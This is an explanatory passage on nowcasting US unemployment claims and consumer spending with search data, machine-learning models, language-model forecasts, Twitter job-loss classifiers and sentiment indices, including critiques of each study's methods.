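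The available data also change from day to day, so Borup and colleagues estimate ten versions of the equation, one for each of the ten days before a claims release. A claims week runs from Sunday to Saturday, and they allow two days for Google's data to appear. On the Monday of the claims week, the latest seven days of searches therefore all belong to the previous week. On the following Monday, three days before the release, they match the claims week exactly. The Department of Labor publishes the previous week's claims on the Thursday between those Mondays, so until then the equation has to use claims from two weeks earlier.

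### Penalised regression

Penalised regression solves the problem of too many predictors by charging a price for large coefficients. The most popular version is the LASSO (least absolute shrinkage and selection operator), which chooses the coefficients that minimise

$$\frac{1}{2T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\left(y_t-\hat{y}_t\right)^2+\lambda\sum_{j=1}^{722}|\beta_j|$$

where $T$ is the number of weeks, $\hat{y}_t$ is the equation's prediction for week $t$ and $\beta_j$ is the coefficient on predictor $j$. The first part rewards a close fit to past claims. The second part, the penalty, grows with the size of the coefficients, and the number $\lambda$ sets how heavy it is. If $\lambda$ is zero, the result is ordinary regression. As $\lambda$ rises, more and more coefficients become exactly zero, which removes those predictors from the equation.

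The LASSO has a weakness when predictors are nearly identical, as "file for unemployment" and "to file for unemployment" are. Suppose two identical series deserve a total weight of 1. Giving one of them all the weight costs 1 in absolute values, and so does giving each of them half. The LASSO therefore has no reason to prefer either solution and tends to keep one series arbitrarily. The elastic net adds squared coefficients to the penalty:

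$$\lambda\sum_{j}\left[\tfrac{1}{2}(1-\delta)\,\beta_j^2+\delta\,|\beta_j|\right]$$

The squared part of the elastic net's penalty is 1 for a single weight of 1 but only 0.5 for two weights of 0.5, so the elastic net spreads the weight over similar terms. With $\delta=1$ it is the LASSO, and with $\delta=0$ it is an older method called ridge regression. Borup and colleagues set $\delta$ to 0.5.

With a single standardised predictor and $\lambda=0.1$, the three penalties have these effects:

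| Ordinary regression coefficient | LASSO | Elastic net | Ridge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.43 | 0.45 |
| 0.08 | 0 | 0.03 | 0.07 |

All three shrink the coefficients. Only the LASSO drops the weak predictor here, though the elastic net would also drop it if its coefficient were below 0.05. Another remedy is to compress the predictors into a few combinations, as partial least squares does in the Chicago Fed's unemployment forecast.

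### Neural networks

In a linear equation, an extra ten points on the index for "file for unemployment" adds the same number of claims whether the index stood at 10 or at 90. A neural network allows the effect to vary. Its building block, called a neuron, takes a weighted sum of the inputs and replaces any negative result with zero:

$$h_m=\max\left(0,\; w_{m,0}+\sum_{j=1}^{722}w_{m,j}\,x_j\right) \qquad \hat{y}=v_0+\sum_{m}v_m h_m$$

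Each neuron $h_m$ stays at zero until its weighted sum passes a threshold and then rises in a straight line. The prediction $\hat{y}$ is the sum of many such neurons with different thresholds, which together can approximate almost any smooth curve. Networks with several layers apply the same operation to the previous layer's neurons.

Borup and colleagues use neural networks with one, two and three layers. The smallest has 104 neurons and about 75,000 weights to estimate from 520 weeks of data, so they add a LASSO penalty to limit overfitting. The result also depends on the random starting values, so they train each network ten times and average the predictions.

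### Random forests, and choosing searches in 26 countries

A regression tree makes predictions by sorting past observations into groups. The algorithm tries every predictor and threshold, for example whether the index for "unemployment office" was above 40, and splits the data where the two groups differ most in their outcomes. It then splits each group the same way. The prediction for a new week is the average outcome of the group it falls into. A tree with many splits has tiny groups and overfits badly.

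A random forest averages the predictions of hundreds of decision trees. Each tree uses a random draw of the past observations and a random subset of the predictors, so the trees make different errors, many of which cancel out. Because every prediction is an average of past outcomes, a forest can't predict a value above the highest in its training data. Seasonally adjusted weekly new unemployment claims peaked at 665,000 in the 2008 recession. A forest trained on the level of claims from 2005 to 2019 could not have predicted more than that in March 2020, when weekly claims reached millions.

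Forests can also choose predictors. Caperna, Colagrossi and colleagues (2022), in *A babel of web-searches*, needed search terms to predict unemployment rates in the EU countries, and a keyword list covering every language and benefit system would have been hard to write by hand. They started from Google's "unemployment" topic and collected the related searches in each country, 382 of them in Germany. Including the previous month's values gave 764 predictors for Germany, with 80 months of data.

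To shorten the lists, they used the Boruta algorithm. It makes a shuffled copy of every predictor, which destroys any real link with unemployment, and keeps only the predictors that are more useful to a random forest than the best of the shuffled copies. They also tried selecting predictors with the LASSO. The benchmark predicted each country's unemployment rate from its own past. With all the searches included, the random forest was significantly more accurate than this benchmark in 8 of 26 countries and the LASSO in 4. After selection, these counts rose to 16 for the random forest and 18 for the LASSO.

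This gain is probably overstated. Caperna and colleagues tested their forecasts only on months later than those they used for fitting, but they selected the search terms once, using the whole period, including the test months. Terms that happened to move with unemployment during the test months were therefore more likely to be selected. Some terms that both algorithms selected look like coincidences, such as "eurovision" in Sweden and "frankrijk", the Dutch word for France, in the Netherlands.

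An experiment by Gogas (2026), in *4Cast Lab*, illustrates how large this error can be. Gogas generated 80 observations and 120 predictors of random noise, and measured how well a model could sort the observations into two classes, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The model had no predictive ability, but it scored 0.77 when Gogas selected the predictors once, using all the data. Repeating the selection at each step without the held-out data lowered the score to 0.42, about what chance would produce.

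### Averaging several models

Researchers can't know in advance which method will do best, so many average the predictions of several. If $M$ models are equally accurate, with an error variance of $\sigma^2$ and a correlation of $\rho$ between the errors of any two, the error variance of their average is

$$\sigma^2\left(\rho+\frac{1-\rho}{M}\right)$$

With five models whose errors have a correlation of 0.8, the error variance of the average is 0.84 times $\sigma^2$, so the RMSE falls by about 8%. Averaging reduces only the errors that the models don't share, so if all five miss a surge, the average misses it too.

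Borup and colleagues average their five models, which are the LASSO, the elastic net and the three networks, with equal weights.

### How well the claims model did

The test covered about 290 weeks, from the first week of January 2015 to the first week of August 2020. Borup and colleagues re-estimated every model each week on the latest ten years of data. Their autoregressive benchmark used only the latest published claims figure. The table divides each model's RMSE by that of the benchmark, so 0.75 means an RMSE 25% smaller than the benchmark's.

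| Days before release | Days of searches from the claims week | LASSO, unadjusted | Two-layer network, unadjusted | Average of five, unadjusted | LASSO, seasonally adjusted | Two-layer network, seasonally adjusted | Average of five, seasonally adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 0.75 | 0.84 | 0.75 | 0.83 | 0.91 | 0.84 |
| 7 | 3 | 0.65 | 0.52 | 0.59 | 0.68 | 0.69 | 0.71 |
| 5 | 5 | 0.55 | 0.43 | 0.50 | 0.49 | 0.58 | 0.53 |
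| 3 | 7 | 0.50 | 0.37 | 0.43 | 0.45 | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 5 | 0.53 | 0.55 | 0.50 | 0.46 | 0.54 | 0.48 |

For unadjusted claims, the models that used search data had an RMSE about 25% below the benchmark's ten days before the release and about 55% below it three days before. For seasonally adjusted claims, the reductions were about 15% and 45%. The models improved as more searches from the claims week became available.

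Newer official data also reduced error. When Thursday's release replaced a two-week-old figure with a one-week-old one, the benchmark's RMSE for unadjusted claims fell 38%, from 569,418 to 352,507.

Neural networks were nearly always the most accurate for unadjusted claims, and linear models for seasonally adjusted ones. Borup and colleagues found that the networks' predictions for unadjusted claims rose more steeply when searches were at extreme levels, which a linear equation cannot reproduce. For adjusted claims, the relationship was close to a straight line, so the extra flexibility brought little benefit and added noise. Accuracy also varied widely between networks. Three days before the release of unadjusted claims, the two-layer network had a ratio of 0.37 and the three-layer network 0.55. The average of all five models was never far behind the best one, so it is the safer choice for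 someone who has to pick a method beforehand.

The pandemic accounts for most of these gains. The benchmark's RMSE of 352,507 is larger than the number of claims in a normal week before March 2020, about 250,000. A no-change forecast missed the week ending 21 March by around 2.6 million, an error that would make up nearly a fifth of the benchmark's total squared error over the 290 weeks.

Borup and colleagues tested whether the gains depended on the crisis. When claims were at their pre-crisis average, no model with searches was significantly more accurate than the benchmark. In a separate comparison, the gain was significant in weeks without strict lockdown rules, but measured in squared error, it was less than a thousandth of the gain under lockdown. The working paper prints identical figures for adjusted and unadjusted claims in these tests, presumably by mistake, so the results may hold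 for only one of the two series.

Past claims were the best predictor until the pandemic. To measure importance, Borup and colleagues calculated how much a model's average prediction changes as one predictor varies, and expressed this as a share of the total for all predictors. In the LASSO models estimated on data to the end of 2019, the latest claims figure had a share of roughly 0.25 to 0.45 in the early nowcasts, far more than any single search term. Once the data included spring 2020, the claims figure dropped out of the top 25 predictors in the models used three days before the release. Searches from the Saturday that ended the claims week had a combined share of 0.73 in the LASSO. The most useful search terms also changed, from a mix that included "workers compensation" and names of states to phrases about applying for benefits.

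Because of this shift, they re-estimated the models every week. A model estimated only once, in 2019, would have kept the searches in the smaller role they had before the pandemic. Adding ten daily financial and news indicators, including stock returns and market volatility, improved accuracy slightly at best and often reduced it.

### A contest among 73,884 models of consumer services

The most thorough comparison of algorithms for consumer spending comes from the US Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA). BEA has to publish its first estimates of each quarter's GDP before one of BEA's main sources, a Census Bureau survey of service companies, is complete. The full survey arrives 75 days after the quarter ends and covers about $4.2 trillion of the $9.8 trillion that Americans spent on services in 2018. Revisions to the parts of personal consumption expenditures (PCE) that depend on this survey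 averaged $11 billion a quarter. *Off to the Races* (Chen, Dunn and colleagues, 2022) tested whether machine learning and faster data could predict the survey results and so reduce the revisions.

They predicted the quarterly growth of 188 series from the survey, such as the revenue of doctors' offices. The data covered only 31 quarters, from spring 2010 to early 2018. They kept the last 12 for testing and predicted each one with models estimated on all the quarters before it. They combined nine algorithms with different mixtures of five kinds of data: jobs by industry, consumer prices, card transactions from the payment processor First Data, Google Trends, and past values of the survey. Some models used all the variables and others only those with an obvious link to the industry. That made 393 models for each series, or 73,884 in total.

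With only 12 test quarters, the best of 393 models could easily have ranked first by luck. Chen and colleagues therefore ran a regression on the errors of all the models instead of picking the best one. The regression estimated how much each choice of algorithm or data raised or lowered the RMSE on average, allowing for the fact that some industries are harder to predict than others.

| Choice | Average effect on RMSE (percentage points of growth) |
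|---|---|
| **Algorithm, compared with stepwise regression** | |
| Random forest | −0.56 |
| Gradient boosting | −0.43 |
| LASSO | −0.16 |
| Ridge regression | +0.04 |
| Single regression tree | +0.69 |
| Average growth of the last four quarters | +2.16 |
| **Data, compared with Google Trends** | |
| Jobs by industry | −0.97 |
| Past values of the survey | −0.87 |
| Card transactions | −0.81 |
| Consumer prices | −0.39 |
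| **Only variables with an obvious link, compared with all variables** | +0.28 |

Stepwise regression, the reference method, adds variables to an ordinary regression one at a time. Gradient boosting builds very small trees one after another, fitting each one to the errors left by the earlier ones. The choice of algorithm mattered more than the data, with a gap of 2.7 points between the best and worst algorithms.

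Google Trends was the weakest of the five data sources. The two strongest were official statistics that had been available for years, followed closely by card transactions. Using card data instead of Google searches as the only source reduced the error by 0.81 points, and adding card data to one other source reduced it by 0.50 points. Adding Google searches to another source increased the error by 0.31 points. These results concern quarterly growth in services in calm years, so searches can still be useful for predicting claims in a crisis.

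Chen and colleagues then calculated how the published figures would have changed if the BEA had used random forests for only the 20 of 71 spending components where they improved most consistently on its existing methods. Revisions to total PCE would have been about 12% smaller, a reduction of roughly $2 billion a quarter. Revisions would have been 11% smaller for health care and 26% smaller for transport.

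The 12% is probably an overestimate. Chen and colleagues had too little data for a separate test, so they chose both the algorithm and the 20 components using the same 12 quarters on which they measured the improvement. The period also contained no recession, and they expected the forests to understate a deep one because forests can't predict growth outside its past range. The quality of the survey was another limit, with prediction error rising by 0.56 points for each extra percentage point of sampling error in a series.

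The econometrician Diebold (2019), discussing an early version of Chen and colleagues' study at a conference, argued that the ability of machine learning to fit curves probably matters little for this kind of data, while averaging many models probably matters a lot. The results in the table fit this view. A single regression tree, which can fit curves, did worse than stepwise regression, but a random forest, which averages 500 trees, did best. The LASSO, which fits only straight lines, came third. The evidence isn't conclusive because each tree in the forest also uses a random subset of the variables, which may explain some of the improvement.

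Diebold also asked how the study dealt with trend and seasonality, which matters because the target was growth without seasonal adjustment. Economists who work with time series have well-developed methods for trends, seasonal patterns and gradual changes in the economy. Diebold suggested adding past values of the predictors and of all 188 survey series, and predicting total spending directly as well as building it up from its parts. A last concern was the use of private data to construct public statistics. Chen and colleagues acknowledged the risk, since a data supplier can fail, raise its prices or come under new management.

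### Pre-trained models

The models above learn only from data assembled for one task. Pre-trained time-series models, also called foundation models, first learn general patterns from a very large number of series. *From Vector Autoregressions to AI-based Time Series Forecasting* (2026) describes zero-shot forecasting, in which such a model receives the history of a new series and predicts its next values without re-estimation. This approach could suit economics, where histories are short.

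The US unemployment rate is hard to forecast from its past values alone. Gogas tested ten machine-learning models and several standard forecasting programs on data from April 2010 to August 2025. One month ahead, the no-change forecast had an RMSE of 0.824 points, and the best alternative, a random forest, improved on it by only 1%, to 0.816. A standard automatic program for autoregressive models did 17% worse than the no-change forecast. The jump from 4.4% to 14.8% in April 2020 alone accounts for about 86% of the no-change forecast's squared error, and no model that uses only past unemployment could have predicted it.

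Carriero, Pettenuzzo and Shekhar (2026), in *MACROCAST*, built a small pre-trained model for economic data and took unusual care to avoid look-ahead bias. When a large model is trained on real series, its training data may include the values it is supposed to forecast, or later revisions of earlier figures. To avoid this, they first trained their model on about ten million artificial series, cutting each one at a random point and having the model predict the rest. They then adapted it for each forecast date with series simulated from standard economic models, which they estimated on the vintage available at that date. This second step takes nine minutes.

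They tested the model on 126 monthly US series. It was more accurate than an autoregressive benchmark in about 80% of the combinations of series and forecast horizon, and for 86% of the series one month ahead. It also matched or beat Amazon's Chronos-2, which has about 120 times as many parameters (120 million). This is good evidence that pre-training works for economic data in general. But the percentages count wins across very different series, so they don't establish how large the gain is for unemployment or consumption.

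Language models can use past values and also search the web for news, official releases and other forecasts. They may also remember past outcomes from their training, so Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Take the Pulse of the Economy?*, tested them only on figures that did not exist yet. In a test covering November 2025 to March 2026, four models with web search (GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and two versions of Qwen3) predicted 16 US indicators every hour until the official release. The indicators included the unemployment rate, retail sales and inflation-adjusted PCE.

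Zhao and colleagues scored the predictions by their relevance to the stock market. For each release, they multiplied the difference between a model's prediction and the Bloomberg consensus by the usual effect of such a surprise on share prices. They then compared the result with the actual change in share prices in the half-hour after the release. A score of 0 means the model did as well as the consensus, and 1 is a perfect score.

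GPT-5 scored 0.004 overall, a tie with the consensus, and the other three models scored somewhat lower. All four scored close to zero on the two labour market indicators, the unemployment rate and payroll employment. Zhao and colleagues attribute this to noise in the household survey, which no forecaster can predict. The models did worse on consumer indicators. On average across the models, consumer prices, retail sales and the PCE price index accounted for 87% of the shortfall against the consensus.

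In a second test, Zhao and colleagues simulated hourly one-dollar bets on the prediction market Polymarket. The best language model's bets on the unemployment rate earned more than bets based on the Chicago Fed's nowcast. The many hundreds of bets all depended on two monthly releases, so this is weak evidence of skill. The four models also date from 2025, and developers have since released stronger ones.

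A language model's score also depended on how researchers set it up. In July and August 2026, Zhao and colleagues compared a single Claude Sonnet 4.5 with a team in which one copy of the model researched the figure and another checked it independently. The single model scored −0.080 and the team 0.020. The single model's predictions strayed too far from the consensus. Its predicted surprises averaged 0.97 on a standardised scale, compared with an actual average of 0.62, and it got the direction right only 38% of the time. The team's predicted surprises averaged 0.26, and it got the direction right 54% of the time. Combining two independent estimates may have pulled the team's predictions towards the consensus, much as averaging does for statistical models.

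## Social media posts about losing a job

A social media post saying "I just lost my job" is clearer evidence of a job loss than a Google search for "unemployment office". Posts also come from user accounts, so researchers can estimate the age, sex and location of the people who write them, which Google Trends doesn't allow. But few people announce a job loss in public, so researchers need an enormous number of posts. Most researchers have used Twitter (now X). Some measure the mood of posts, as Proserpio, Counts and Jain did in *The Psychology of Job Loss*. Others count the people who say they are out of work, which is closer to what the official figures measure.

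### Counting phrases

Antenucci, Cafarella and colleagues (2014), in *Using Social Media to Measure Labor Market Flows*, built a job-loss index at the University of Michigan from 19.3 billion tweets, a 10% sample of all those posted between July 2011 and early November 2013. In preliminary work, they searched by computer for phrases whose frequency moved with unemployment. None of the 100 most highly correlated phrases was plausibly related to it, which is unsurprising given about a billion phrases to choose from and only 28 months of data.

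Antenucci and colleagues picked the phrases themselves. Their ten signals included "lost my job", "laid off" and "unemployment", along with common misspellings, and about one tweet in 8,000 matched. Some phrases produced false matches. Tweets with variants of "lost my work" were almost never about employment, and many described computer problems, so they dropped the phrase. "Pink slip", an American term for a notice of dismissal, spiked in December 2012, probably because a footwear brand had just launched an advertising campaign of that name with the football player Tom Brady. Tweets containing "unemployment" were about a third more common in weeks when the Bureau of Labor Statistics published its monthly jobs report, so they estimated this effect with a regression and subtracted it.

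The researchers combined the ten signals by calculating their first principal component, the weighted sum that captures the most variation across all ten. It accounted for 43% of that variation and gave "pink slip" very little weight. Each week, they regressed initial claims on this component, using only the data available by then. The fitted value for the latest week was the University of Michigan Social Media Job Loss Index.

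On its own, the component explained 53% of the variation in initial claims, compared with 64% for the consensus forecast. Adding the component to the consensus raised the figure only to 66%. As a harder test, Antenucci and colleagues used the real-time index to predict the consensus forecast's errors. The index explained 15% of the variance of the errors measured against the first published claims, and 19% against the revised claims. Removing 15% of the variance lowers the RMSE by about 8%. The 8% slightly overstates the improvement, because they estimated the weight on the index from the same weeks.

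Some disagreements between the Michigan index and the official figures were due to problems with the official figures. In September 2013, reported unemployment claims in California fell by 25,412 in one week, partly because of computer updates at the state agency. The index showed no such fall.

The index worked for about three years. Its predictions began to diverge from actual claims in mid-2014, and the two had not converged again when Conrad, Gagnon-Bartsch and colleagues reported this in *Social Media as an Alternative to Surveys of Opinions About the Economy* in 2019. Antenucci and colleagues had warned that changes in how people use social media could make the relationship unstable, and they saw weekly re-estimation as one way to deal with this. But their regression always started in July 2011, so by mid-2014 it covered about 150 weeks. Each new week made up less than 1% of the data,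 and the estimates could change only slowly.

### Training a model to recognise job loss

A list of phrases misses people who describe losing a job in other words. A classifier, a model that sorts texts into categories, can learn these different wordings from examples. In *Measuring Job Loss during the Pandemic Recession in Real Time with Twitter Data* (2023), Aizenman, Brennan and colleagues at the Federal Reserve further trained a neural network that had already learned language from other text, so that it could recognise tweets about job loss. Their daily indicator tracked job loss well in the pandemic recession, when initial claims for unemployment benefits were an imperfect signal. It also improved predictions of monthly unemployment flows, the official counts of people moving into or out of unemployment, beyond what weekly claims could do.

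Lee, Tonneau and colleagues (2025), in *Can social media reliably estimate unemployment?*, tested the method in more detail. They collected the posts of 31.5 million US users, almost a tenth of the country's population, and trained a classifier called JoblessBERT. BERT is a type of language model that represents each word according to the words around it. They started from a version that had learned from large amounts of unlabelled social media text, then taught it to recognise unemployment using active learning, in which the model helps to choose its own training examples:

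1. They selected tweets with job-related wording, such as "laid off" or "need" followed by "job", and paid online workers to judge whether the author was unemployed. This gave them 4,506 labelled tweets.
2. They trained the classifier on these tweets and used it to search for others that would teach it the most, including ones with unfamiliar wording.
3. Workers labelled the new tweets, and the researchers trained the classifier again.
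4. After 13 rounds they had another 4,332 labelled tweets, for a total of 8,838.

Active learning helped because disclosures are so rare that a random sample of tweets would have contained almost none. JoblessBERT learned to recognise misspellings and slang, such as "needa job", that a keyword list would likely miss. It also learned to distinguish an author's own unemployment from someone else's, scoring "I am unemployed" at 0.99 and "My brother doesn't have a job" at 0.23 on a scale from 0 to 1.

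Lee and colleagues compared JoblessBERT with a list of 75 phrases on 3,546 labelled tweets. Of the tweets the phrase list flagged, 93.1% disclosed unemployment (its precision), and it found 29.3% of all such tweets (its recall). At the same precision, JoblessBERT had a recall of 76.5%. Out of 1,000 tweets disclosing unemployment, the list would find 293 and flag about 22 other tweets by mistake, while JoblessBERT would find 765 and flag about 57 by mistake.

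In the full dataset, JoblessBERT identified nearly 13 times as many unemployed users as the list, although its recall was only 2.6 times as high. False matches may explain part of the difference. The 3,546 test tweets can't have been a random sample of Twitter, because Lee and colleagues estimated that around one in 10,000 tweets discloses unemployment, and a random sample of that size would have contained one at most. When disclosures are that rare, even a low false-positive rate produces many false matches, so precision on ordinary tweets is probably lower than 93%. A steady rate of false matches would matter little to the forecasts, which depend mainly on changes in the number of disclosures.

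The classifier also measures something slightly different from initial claims, because a user who has been out of work for six months can post about it every week. The most common phrase on the list was "I need a job", which students and people who want more hours of work can also write.

### Correcting for who uses Twitter

Lee and colleagues' index was the share of active users who had posted in the past seven days that they were unemployed. Active users were those who had posted anything in that time, and a user who disclosed unemployment several times counted once.

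Twitter users are younger than the population, which distorts this share. Post-stratification is the standard correction. It calculates the rate within each group of users and then averages the groups according to their size in the population, not their size on Twitter:

$$\tilde{u}=\frac{\sum_g L_g\,\dfrac{U_g}{N_g}}{\sum_g L_g}$$

Here $U_g$ is the number of users in group $g$ who disclose unemployment, $N_g$ is the number of active users in the group, and $L_g$ is the group's size in the real labour force.

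Suppose 70% of users are young, and 1.0% of young users report being out of work, compared with 0.4% of older users. The raw rate is 0.7 × 1.0 + 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.82%. If 25% of the labour force is young, the corrected rate is 0.25 × 1.0 + 0.75 × 0.4 = 0.55%.

If this gap never changed, a forecasting regression could offset it with a smaller coefficient on the index. The correction matters when job losses shift between groups. If the rate among older users doubles to 0.8%, the raw rate rises 15%, from 0.82% to 0.94%. The corrected rate rises 55%, from 0.55% to 0.85%, which is much closer to the actual change in the labour market.

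Lee and colleagues used 408 groups, combining four age groups, two sexes, and the 50 states plus Washington, D.C. Twitter doesn't publish its users' ages, so they inferred age and sex with a model that looks at profile pictures and other account details. In earlier tests, the model identified sex well, scoring about 91 out of 100, but age poorly, scoring 52. Roughly 30% of users had no usable picture, so the researchers assigned them an age and sex at random, in the same proportions as the users they could classify.

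Errors in predicted age weaken the correction. In the example above, if the model assigned 30% of each age group to the other, the rate would be 0.91% among users labeled young and 0.70% among those labeled older. Weighting these rates by each group's share of the population gives 0.75%, so the correction closes only about a quarter of the gap between 0.82% and 0.55%.

Even so, weighting improved the JoblessBERT index, which reduced forecast errors by 54.3% with weighting and by 38.6% without it. It made little difference for the phrase list (28.5% with weighting and 29.1% without), perhaps because the list found too few people to fill 408 groups reliably. Weighting also can't correct for differences in how willing people are to post about losing a job. Lee and colleagues see only what users disclose, so they can't check whether a jobless 45-year-old on Twitter is as likely to mention being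 out of work as a jobless 25-year-old.

### From the index to a forecast

The forecasts come from a regression that predicts claims in week $t$ on day $d$:

$$\hat{y}_{t,d}=c+\sum_{i=0}^{6}\theta_i\,\tilde{u}_{t,d-i}+\sum_{j}\beta_j\,y_{t-j}+\gamma f_t$$

The first sum contains the index values for the last seven days. Each daily value covers a week of posts, so together they span 13 days. The second sum contains past claims, typically for about four weeks, and $f_t$ is the consensus forecast, which is included only once it is available. Lee and colleagues re-estimated the coefficients every week on the previous four years of data. They compared this model with a benchmark that uses only past claims and the consensus.

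The first test forecasts, for January 2020, therefore needed an index going back to 2016, although the article describes the posts as coming from 2020 to 2022. According to the supplement, the researchers collected 15.7 billion posts going back to January 2009, so the index for the training years comes from older posts by the same 31.5 million accounts. This probably makes the early index a little less reliable, because people who left Twitter before the data were collected may be missing, and an age inferred from one profile will be too high for some users' older posts.

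A second timing problem is that the classifier was trained on tweets posted up to December 2020, which workers labelled in the first half of 2021. Lee and colleagues' forecast of claims for March 2020 therefore relied on a model trained on posts about job loss from that spring. This is a form of look-ahead bias, even though the regression used only figures available at the time.

The forecasts for the week ending 21 March 2020 show how much this could matter:

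| Model | Forecast on Friday 20 March | Forecast on Wednesday 25 March |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark (past claims and consensus) | 0.33m | 0.33m |
| Benchmark plus phrase list | 2.32m | 2.52m |
| Benchmark plus JoblessBERT | 2.66m | 2.80m |
| Official claims, first release on 26 March | 2.90m | 2.90m |

Most of the improvement comes from the phrase list. Look-ahead bias can explain little of its success, because the list contains expressions such as "I just lost my job" that people used long before the pandemic. JoblessBERT's further gain of about 340,000 claims on the Friday is less certain.

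These forecasts are impressive because the model's coefficients come from data for four calm years. Choi and Varian's search model, also estimated on calm years, predicted only 0.27 million claims for the same week. The link between posts and claims seems to have changed less in the crisis than the link between searches and claims, perhaps because news about unemployment leads fewer people to post that they are unemployed than to search for information about it.

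The benchmark of 0.33 million poorly reflects what economists expected by 25 March because it uses the consensus from the previous Friday. By the time of the release, private forecasts ranged from one million to four million. The estimate of 2.80 million was still very good compared with those forecasts, but its advantage was much smaller than the table implies.

### What the 54.3% measures

Lee and colleagues made forecasts on each of the 14 days before a release and averaged the results. Over those days, adding the JoblessBERT index reduced the benchmark's RMSE by 54.3%. In *Estimating unemployment rates with social media data* (2025), a press release about the study, this figure appears as an improvement on industry consensus forecasts. For most of the 14 days, however, economists had not yet published a consensus for the week in question:

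| Forecast day | Latest claims in the benchmark | Consensus for the target week? | Benchmark's RMSE (standard deviations of claims) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thursday to the next Wednesday (7 days) | Two weeks before the target week | No | 0.67 at the start |
| Thursday of the target week | One week before | No | 0.46 |
| Friday to the Wednesday before release (6 days) | One week before | Yes | 0.43 |

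On eight of the 14 days, the 54.3% average reduction in error therefore reflects a comparison with a regression on past claims alone. But the missing consensus does not account for all of the gain. On the first day, the model with posts was about as accurate as the benchmark was at the end of the target week, so its error was roughly 36% below the benchmark's that day. To average 54.3%, the reduction must have been larger on some later days, when the benchmark used more information. Lee and colleagues also compared the models at the end of the target week, when the benchmark included the consensus, and the model with posts was the most accurate in each year from 2020 to 2022.

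The consensus may have been a weak benchmark. Bloomberg's economists forecast seasonally adjusted claims, while Lee and colleagues predicted unadjusted ones, and the supplement describes no conversion. In the week before Thanksgiving 2025, a perfect forecast of the adjusted figure (218,000) would have missed the unadjusted one by about 29,000. The regression can correct for some of this difference, but it has no seasonal terms. A fairer test would compare the post-based forecasts with the economists' errors on adjusted claims, the figure they were trying to predict.

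A single week also has a large effect on the result. The jump from 252,000 claims to 2.9 million was 4.1 standard deviations, so one standard deviation is about 650,000 claims. The benchmark's error of 0.43 is therefore about 280,000 claims, more than Americans filed in a normal week before the pandemic. On Friday 20 March, the benchmark missed by 2.57 million claims, about four standard deviations. That miss accounts for more than half of its total squared error at that horizon over 156 weeks. If the benchmark had predicted that week as accurately as JoblessBERT did, with its other errors unchanged, its RMSE would have been about a third lower.

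To check whether the posts helped only when unemployment was in the news, Lee and colleagues sorted the test weeks into four groups by how often people searched Google for "unemployment". JoblessBERT's error, as a share of the standard deviation of claims, was only 15% higher in the quietest group than in the busiest. Adding a Google Trends index improved the benchmark, but the model with posts remained significantly more accurate, so posts contain information that this index lacks. This doesn't show that posts beat searches in general, because the index was much simpler than the 103 search terms and daily coefficients that Borup and colleagues used to predict claims.

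### States and cities

Posts could be most useful for local forecasts, because individual states have no consensus forecast. Lee and colleagues estimated a separate model for each state and compared it with a benchmark based on past state and national claims. JoblessBERT reduced the error by 36.2% on average, and by 28.4% when the benchmark also included state-level Google searches.

The gains were smaller in cities. Across 45 cities, JoblessBERT's error was 23.0% below the benchmark's and only 8.4% below the phrase list's. The day before the release, its RMSE was 0.73 standard deviations for cities and 0.45 for states. Predicting the average every week would give an RMSE of 1, so the city model explained about half of the variation in claims and the state model about 80%. JoblessBERT did better in cities where more people used Twitter and where claims changed more from week to week.

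Ten of the cities published claims irregularly or rarely. For these, Lee and colleagues used state claims in place of the missing city figures and took the coefficients from the state's model. The errors were similar to those for cities with regular data, which suggests that posts can help fill gaps in local statistics.

Posts can also help detect mistakes in official data, as they did in California in 2013. In one week of May 2020, reported claims in Connecticut jumped from 36,148 to 298,680, and a week later the state corrected the figure to 30,046. The JoblessBERT index showed no spike, so an official watching it would have had good reason to doubt the number.

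This work required posts from tens of millions of people, which have been much harder to obtain since Twitter restricted access to its data in 2023. Lee and colleagues therefore tested how much accuracy they would lose with fewer users. When they kept a random half of the users, the average error rose by 44.3%. When they kept the half most likely to disclose unemployment, judging by age, sex, state and account activity, it rose by only 13.1%.

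## Sentiment in news, posts and surveys

The Twitter models that predict unemployment claims count people who say they are out of work. Most other research on economic text estimates how optimistic or pessimistic the writing sounds, which is a vaguer measure. Economists call this sentiment, and they use the same word for what households tell interviewers about the economy. News articles, social media posts and survey answers come from different people, so the three kinds of sentiment can move in different directions in the same month.

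Survey sentiment is the oldest kind. For more than 75 years the University of Michigan has asked Americans about their own finances and the country's economy. Its Index of Consumer Sentiment uses five questions, such as whether the household is better or worse off financially than a year ago, and whether the next twelve months will bring good or bad times for business. For each question, the researchers calculate a score $X$ by subtracting the percentage of unfavourable answers from the percentage of favourable ones and adding 100. They then combine the five scores:

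$$\text{Index}=\frac{X_1+X_2+X_3+X_4+X_5}{6.7558}+2$$

The divisor and the added 2 keep the index comparable with its early years. If favourable and unfavourable answers balance on every question, the index is 76. At the record low of 44.8, in May 2026, unfavourable answers outnumbered favourable ones by an average of about 42 percentage points per question.

The Conference Board, a business research organisation, publishes a similar index that puts more weight on jobs. Gallup's index uses two questions about the national economy and none about the household's own finances. Nowcasters like these surveys because the results come out quickly. Michigan published a preliminary index for December 2026 on 4 December, about six weeks before the first retail sales figure for that month.

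### How a sentence becomes a number

Researchers can get different sentiment scores for the same sentence, such as "Unemployment is at a record low," depending on the method they use.

The simplest method is a word list. One list, made for speeches by Federal Reserve officials, scores words such as "rise" and "high" as +1 and words such as "fall" and "low" as −1. The sentence scores −1 on this list, which means that unemployment is going down. A list that sorts words into good and bad news could also give "low" a negative score, but it would then treat the sentence as bad news.

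Sentiment scores can use grammar to avoid treating "low unemployment" as bad news. In *Forecasting with Economic News*, Barbaglia, Consoli and Manzan (2022) score only the words that depend grammatically on a chosen term, and reverse the sign if the term itself is negative. If "low" scores −0.3 and "unemployment" also has a negative score, the sentence scores +0.3, which counts as good news.

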